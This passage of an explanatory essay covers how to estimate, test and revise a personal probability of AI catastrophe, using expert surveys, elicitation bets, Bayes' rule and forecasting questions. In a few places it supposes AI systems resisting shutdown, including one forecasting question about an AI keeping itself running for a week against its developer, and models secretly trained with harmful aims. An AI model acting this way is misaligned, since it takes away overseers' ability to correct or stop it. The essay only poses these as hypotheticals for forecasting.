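Newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. An hour is very little time to justify greater confidence on this question, especially when one of the two speakers had written a book arguing for one answer. Attendees had chosen to come to an event with an alarming title, and some may have felt social pressure to give a higher figure afterwards. The downward shift among experts comes from only two people, so it means little.

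The two studies are less contradictory than they look. A person who hears a good argument for the first time has learned something and may be right to change their mind. Rosenberg and colleagues' participants, by contrast, were arguing with people who had answers ready, and many had probably heard the main arguments before. But the Harvard survey can't show that the audience moved towards the truth. Testing that would require at least a second audience, which listened to an equally practised sceptic for an hour. If newcomers in that audience moved just as far in the other direction, the change would reflect the speaker's skill rather than the strength of the case.

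### If you still disagree

Readers need not adopt the median of any survey, but these considerations make some ways of rejecting one better than others. Three tests can help identify the better ones.

If you can't state the experts' argument in a form they would accept, you have not yet rejected it and should lean more on those who have studied it. For example, someone who dismisses the risk should be able to explain why a machine with no fear of death might still resist being switched off, and someone who expects doom should be able to explain why a sceptic thinks that killing every human would stay difficult even for a very capable AI. Being able to state the argument proves much less, since both sides of the 2023 project could do so and still disagreed.

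Most people have seen nothing about AI that the experts haven't, and staff at AI companies have seen a good deal that outsiders can't. But machine-learning researchers are not experts on epidemics, wars or how slowly a hospital replaces its software. An engineer who runs a power station may know better than they do how long the station could run without people. That knowledge is a good reason to change the part of the estimate it concerns, but it gives the engineer no special insight into when AGI will arrive.

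A reason for dismissing experts should apply whichever conclusion they reach. Someone who rejects AI Impacts' survey because nine in ten people didn't reply should ask whether they would have rejected it if the median answer had been 0.1%. Someone who dismisses company heads' warnings as marketing should be just as wary of their reassurances. The best protection against such bias is to decide whom to trust before seeing their answers, as Elga suggests.

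Suppose a reader's own estimate is 1%, and they decided in advance to give themselves a quarter of the weight and AI researchers the rest. Pooling the odds with the researchers' median of 10% gives

(1/99)^0.25 × (1/9)^0.75 ≈ 0.061

which is a probability of about 6%. With equal weights it would be about 3%. If the reader sees the 6%, dislikes it and only then discovers that AI researchers deserve less weight, they should suspect that they are choosing their experts to fit their conclusion.

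## How one person can set, check and revise an estimate

Suppose a friend asks a reader named Nora how likely AI is to threaten humanity this century, and she answers "one in a million". She hasn't calculated this, and means little more than "no". She can turn it into an estimate in an evening with a pen and a few coins. Her figures illustrate the method and are not numbers to adopt.

### Fixing the event and the dates

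*A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) explains how to interview experts and turn their judgements into probabilities. One of its tools is the clairvoyance test, which a question passes only if someone who could see the whole future could answer it without asking what it means.

The clairvoyant could not answer Nora's question without asking what counts as a threat and which AI she means. Nora defines AGI as AI that can do, as well as an experienced worker, 95% of the jobs people did at a computer in 2026. She defines a threat as an existential catastrophe caused mainly by AI. She replaces "this century" with three deadlines: the end of 2036, the end of 2126, and "ever". The deadline applies to AGI's arrival, so a catastrophe in 2040 from AGI built in 2035 counts towards the 2036 figure.

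People also make assumptions without noticing. In the manual's sample interview, a manager named Ed says yearly sales of a new machine might reach 2,000 at most. The interviewer discovers that Ed has counted only customers in accounting, and Ed raises his figure to 3,000 when he includes everyone else. Nora finds that her "one in a million" covered only robots that decide to kill people and left out a gradual, irreversible handover of decisions to AI.

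### Separate credences for arrival and danger

Before choosing numbers, Nora imagines that AI has taken control by 2060 and explains to herself how it happened. She then does the same for a future in which AGI arrives and all goes well. Staël von Holstein and Matheson recommend this because people tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can tell a convincing story about it, and a second story reduces the influence of the first.

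| Nora's first answers (illustrative) | By 2036 | By 2126 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | 20% | 70% | 80% |
| It threatens humanity, if it arrives | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Product | 0.2% | 0.35% | 0.08% |

The bottom row can't be right, because a threat that comes by 2126 also counts towards "ever". When Nora answered "ever", she was thinking only of AI built in the distant future, which she expects to be safer. She fixes this by giving each period its own figures.

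| Period (illustrative) | AGI arrives in it | Danger if it does | Product | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now to 2036 | 20% | 1% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| 2037 to 2126 | 50% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.45% |
| After 2126 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.46% |

Her hundred-year estimate is now 4,500 times her original answer of "one in a million", and she can't think of any reason to be confident enough in AI's safety to keep that answer.

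### Testing the numbers with bets

To test her 20% estimate for AGI by 2036, Nora compares betting on it with betting, for the same prize, that a spinner will land on the orange part of a wheel. When half the wheel is orange, she prefers the wheel, and when a twentieth is orange, she prefers to bet on AGI. She adjusts the orange part until she doesn't care which bet she gets, and its share of the wheel is then her probability for AGI by 2036. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël von Holstein, 1975) describes how decision analysts at the Stanford Research Institute used such methods in interviews.

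The wheel works best for probabilities between 10% and 90%, because people can't easily tell very thin slices apart. For rarer events, Staël von Holstein and Matheson suggest comparisons such as ten heads in a row from a fair coin, a chance of about one in 1,000. A prize would be worthless to Nora if humanity were extinct, so when estimating the threat itself she asks only which event is more likely.

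| Heads in a row | Chance | Which Nora thinks more likely (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about one in a million | a threat from AI by 2126 |
| 10 | about one in 1,000 | a threat from AI by 2126 |
| 7 | 0.8% | she can't choose |
| 5 | 3% | the coins |

Her answer of 0.8% is nearly twice the 0.45% in her table, which is close enough for numbers this rough. But "one in a million" didn't even match what she already believed.

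Estimating by two methods can expose contradictions. When the interviewer asked Ed for odds, he gave sales above 3,000 a 10% chance. Using the wheel, he later gave sales above 2,500 only a 5% chance, which is inconsistent because sales can't pass 3,000 without passing 2,500. The interviewer trusted the wheel because people asked directly for odds often overstate the chance of extreme results.

Bets can test a range as well. *How to calibrate your confidence intervals* describes a version by the consultant Douglas Hubbard, in which you bet $1,000 either on the truth falling inside your 90% range or on a spinner with a 90% chance of winning. If you prefer the spinner, your range is too narrow. Nora first says that AGI, if it ever comes, has a 90% chance of arriving between 2030 and 2080, but she prefers the spinner. Her range is also too narrow to fit her own table, where she put an eighth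 of her credence on AGI arriving after 2126. That is more than the 10% her range leaves for all dates outside it.

*How the equivalent bet test actually works* stresses that the test puts a number on a credence but can't show that the credence is correct. Someone with a mistaken belief about AI will get an exact figure for that belief.

### Model error and outside estimates

Nora's low figures for danger depend on one argument, that developers will notice problems and fix them before AI is powerful enough to do lasting harm. She is 80% sure of this, and would put the danger at 10% if it were false. Allowing for model error, the chance that the argument is wrong, raises the danger from AGI built by 2036 from 1% to 2.8%, since 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. The same calculation gives 2.4% for AGI built between 2037 and 2126, and about 2.1% for AGI built later. Her hundred-year total rises from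 0.45% to about 1.8%.

Next she compares her dates with other people's. Ord's essay for the research group Forethought gives Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, as an example of someone who expects AGI late, but his median date for fully automating remote work is 2045. Nora's first answers imply a median decades later, and she knows of no obstacle that Erdil has overlooked. She raises her chance of AGI by 2036 to 30% and lowers her chance for 2037 to 2126 to 40%. Her ten-year risk rises from about 0.6% to 0.8%, but her hundred-year risk stays at 1.8% because she has mostly changed when she expects AGI, not how dangerous she thinks it would be.

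Before looking at the outside figures for the danger, she decided to give equal weight to her own estimate, the median superforecaster's and the median AI researcher's. She puts the chance of it ever happening at 2%, the superforecaster at 0.38% and the AI researcher at 10%. Pooling the odds gives 2% again. The match with her own estimate is partly luck, because the two outside figures differ by a factor of 26 and answer different questions.

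### Writing the result down

Nora records a low and a high figure beside each best estimate. For the low figures, she assumes that AGI is less likely than she thinks and has a 0.5% chance of threatening humanity. For the high figures, she assumes that AGI is more likely than she thinks and has a 12% chance of doing so.

| Chance of a threat from AGI built (illustrative) | Low | Best estimate | High |
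|---|---|---|---|
| by 2036 | 0.05% | 0.8% | 6% |
| by 2126 | 0.25% | 1.8% | 11% |
| ever | 0.3% | 2% | 11% |

She writes her reasons below the table. The most important is that nearly four-fifths of her hundred-year figure comes from the one-in-five chance that developers won't fix problems in time. If she learns more about whether they will, she will know which number to change.

### Revising with Bayes' rule

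When new evidence arrives, Nora can update by Bayes' rule, multiplying her odds by the evidence's likelihood ratio. The ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves her odds unchanged, however dramatic it looks.

| Likelihood ratio | Starting from one in a million | Starting from 1.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0003% | 5.2% |
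| 10 | 0.001% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

Evidence that is 1,000 times likelier if AI is a threat than if it isn't is very strong. It would raise a starting estimate of 1.8% to about 95%, but it would raise an estimate of one in a million to only 0.1%. Someone who started at one in a million would need evidence with a ratio of a million to reach 50%. An extreme starting estimate can therefore leave a person almost unmoved by strong evidence. That is appropriate for a lottery ticket, where the low number comes from a tested model, but it is a serious problem for anyone who chose the number because it sounded small.

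Nora moved from one in a million to 1.8% without seeing new evidence, because she had never worked out the first figure. To justify that change by updating, she would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 18,000. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, gives a comic example in which one person presses another for the probability that the next president is a potato. The second person says "one in 10⁵⁰", then "one in 10⁴⁰", and the first accuses them of being a bad Bayesian for changing the number ten-billionfold within seconds. Carlsmith thinks it is better to admit that an old number was wrong than to stay close to it for the sake of consistency.

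### Worry that a person can see coming

Carlsmith mainly discusses people who become much more worried each time a better AI model comes out, even though they expected better models. If their credences were coherent, they could not expect to become more worried *on average*, because today's credence should already equal the average of the credences they might have later, weighted by how likely each one is.

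A person's current estimate limits how likely they can be to raise it sharply later. Suppose someone gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance but thinks there is a 10% chance that they will one day, with good reason, put it at 50%. Half of the cases in which they reach 50% should end in catastrophe, so the overall chance of catastrophe must be at least 5%, not 1%. For the 1% estimate to hold, the chance of ever reaching 50% can be at most 2%, since 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. If they think that chance is higher, they should raise their estimate now. In general, the chance that a credence will one day be x times as high can't exceed 1/x.

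The limit is very strict for tiny probabilities. Carlsmith applies it to an estimate by the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk at one in five million. Someone who holds that estimate must be at least 99.99% sure of never seeing evidence that would justify raising it to 0.2%. Thorstad later called his number too generous, and he doubts that estimating AI risk makes sense as a method. The limit also applies to people who expect disaster. Someone who is 99.99% sure of doom must think there is at most a 1% chance that their confidence will ever fall to 99%.

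The *direction* of a change can still be predictable. In an example from Carlsmith, the next AI model has an 80% chance of being frighteningly clever. The risk of catastrophe is 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so today's credence should be 42%. That credence will probably rise to 50%, but the smaller chance of a larger fall, to 10%, balances this.

A person can expect to become more worried about something that probably won't happen. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. After one mile, you will see a sign if there is no waterfall. You will probably see no sign, and your risk will then rise to 10%. Similarly, someone who expects AGI, but expects it to be safe, might become slightly more worried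 as AGI approaches, but that would not justify a jump to 50%.

Carlsmith made this mistake himself. His 2021 estimate implied that if the relevant kind of AI became possible by 2070, he would be about 92% sure that humanity would be all right. When he imagined facing machines that surpassed people at science, strategy and persuasion, he realised he would be more frightened than that figure suggested, and he raised his estimate of the risk.

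Nora tries the same exercise. She imagines reading in 2035 that AGI exists, and suspects she would then put the danger at 20%, although she wrote 2.8% in her notes. If the 20% would be justified, her 30% chance of AGI by 2036 means she should already put the ten-year risk at 6%, not 0.8%. If she would just be panicking, she should keep her estimate. Carlsmith compares this with a fear of flying. A nervous passenger knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane, but shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. He usually trusts his future self more than his present self, because his future self will have seen more. Nora decides that most of her reaction would be shock, but records 6% as the top of her range.

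Estimates can also shift with mood. A reader of Carlsmith's essay calculated that a coherent person whose estimate is 20% should see less than a 0.5% chance of it rising to 30% and falling back ten times in a row. Someone whose estimate rises and falls like this every month is probably remembering different arguments on different days. To check for this, Nora repeats her assessment on three days and compares her notes.

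### Questions with answers by 2029

Nora can't wait until 2126 to find out whether she is right, so she needs related questions that will be answered soon. Sarma and colleagues list five areas to watch: reasoning about unfamiliar problems, AI's share of AI research, its economic value, spending on computing, and skills that matter for national security, such as hacking. None of these directly measures whether people can control AI, the most important part of Nora's estimate, so she adds questions of her own.

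For each question, she names a deadline and someone who will judge the answer. She avoids relying on people's impressions of how useful AI is. In a 2025 trial cited by Sarma and colleagues, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Before the answer is known, she writes down how likely a "yes" would be under each view she wants to compare.

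One of her questions is whether, by the end of 2028, an outside investigator will confirm that an AI system kept itself running for a week while its developer tried to shut it down. She gives this a 30% chance if she is wrong that developers will fix problems in time, and 3% if she is right. A "yes" would multiply the odds that she is wrong by ten, from 1:4 (20%) to 10:4 (about 71%). Her hundred-year figure would rise from 1.8% to 5.1%.

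| Question (all figures illustrative) | Chance of "yes" | Hundred-year risk after "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, does METR report a model that completes half of the software tasks that take a person a month? | 59% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Do official figures show American output per hour growing by over 3% in both 2027 and 2028? | 22% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| By the end of 2028, does an outside investigator confirm a week-long failure to shut down an AI system? | 8% | 5.1% | 1.5% |
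| By the end of 2029, do outside testers find at least 95% of the harmful aims that a developer has secretly trained into its leading models? | 43% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

In every row, the average of the two possible results, weighted by their chances, is 1.8%. Checking this also prevents a mistake Carlsmith once overheard, when someone worried about AI said they would accept evidence as a reason for concern but only theoretical arguments as a reason for comfort. If a "yes" would make Nora more worried, a "no" has to make her at least slightly less worried.

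The first two questions test her beliefs about when AGI will arrive, and the answers would hardly change her hundred-year risk. They would change her ten-year risk more. A "yes" on month-long tasks, for example, would raise it from 0.8% to 1.1%. The answers to the two questions about control would change her hundred-year risk much more than the answers to the first two.

Sarma and colleagues advise against using such indicators as automatic tripwires, because people dispute what a milestone means even after AI has passed it. Writing down beforehand how each answer would change her estimate makes it harder for Nora to dismiss an unwelcome answer later, though it doesn't settle what the milestone means.

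She scores her forecasts with the Brier score, which averages their squared errors. If only the question about month-long tasks turns out "yes", those errors are 0.17, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.18, and her score is about 0.10. Always saying 50% would score 0.25. She can learn almost nothing about her accuracy from four questions, so she should add dozens of smaller ones about AI, such as next quarter's test scores, and check how often her 80% forecasts come true. She should also compare her score with a forecasting site's on the same questions, because anyone can score well on easy questions.

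### Whether calibration training works

According to *How to calibrate your confidence intervals*, half a day of Hubbard's exercises can make 90% of people almost perfect at giving ranges. A small experiment found a more modest improvement. In *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (2019), Babadimas, Boras and colleagues asked 54 students and recent graduates of an Australian petroleum school for ranges with an 80% chance of containing the right answer. They then sent 25 of them a document that showed how overconfident they had been and suggested giving wider ranges.

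| Share of 80% ranges that contained the answer | Trained group |
|---|---|
| General knowledge, before training | 42% |
| General knowledge, after training | 59% |
| Petroleum engineering, after training | 50% |

The training clearly helped with general knowledge, though the ranges were still much too narrow. It is unclear whether it helped with petroleum engineering. The trained group did better on that test than on its first one, which suggests about half the improvement carried over, but it did no better than the untrained group, which suggests none did. The groups were also poorly matched, because 72% of the untrained group had studied calibration before, compared with 40% of the trained group.

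Older studies that Babadimas and colleagues review also had mixed results. In a 1961 study, practising a series of tasks improved calibration on a different task, but less than on the practised ones. In a 1980 study, the benefit carried over to similar tasks but not dissimilar ones. Babadimas and colleagues suspect that people often don't notice that a new subject calls for the same skill, and that practice on several kinds of problem might help.

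This gives Nora a reason to practise on questions about AI as well as trivia. An hour with a quiz would probably teach her to give wider ranges, but none of these studies tested whether such training improves forecasts about the next century.

### How precise the estimate has to be

Staël von Holstein and Matheson advise spending effort on a probability in proportion to the importance of the decision that depends on it, and gathering more information only while it is worth more than it costs. In their sample interview, the company would break even if it sold 500 of Ed's machines, so the interviewer went back to check Ed's answers about low sales, where a mistake could change the decision.

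Nora has three decisions to make, and an illustrative threshold for each. She would support a law that makes AI companies report accidents if the hundred-year risk were above 0.01%, because the law would cost little. Even her low figure, 0.25%, is well above that. She would stop paying into her pension only if the ten-year risk were above 50%, and her high figure is 6%. She doesn't need more research for either decision, because she would make the same choice at every figure in her range.

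She would also consider leaving her job to work on AI safety if the hundred-year risk were above 5%. Her best estimate is 1.8%, so she would stay for now, but her range of 0.25% to 11% includes the threshold, so a better estimate could change her decision. Of her four questions, only the one about shutting down an AI system could raise her estimate above 5% by itself, so it deserves more of her attention than next quarter's test scores.
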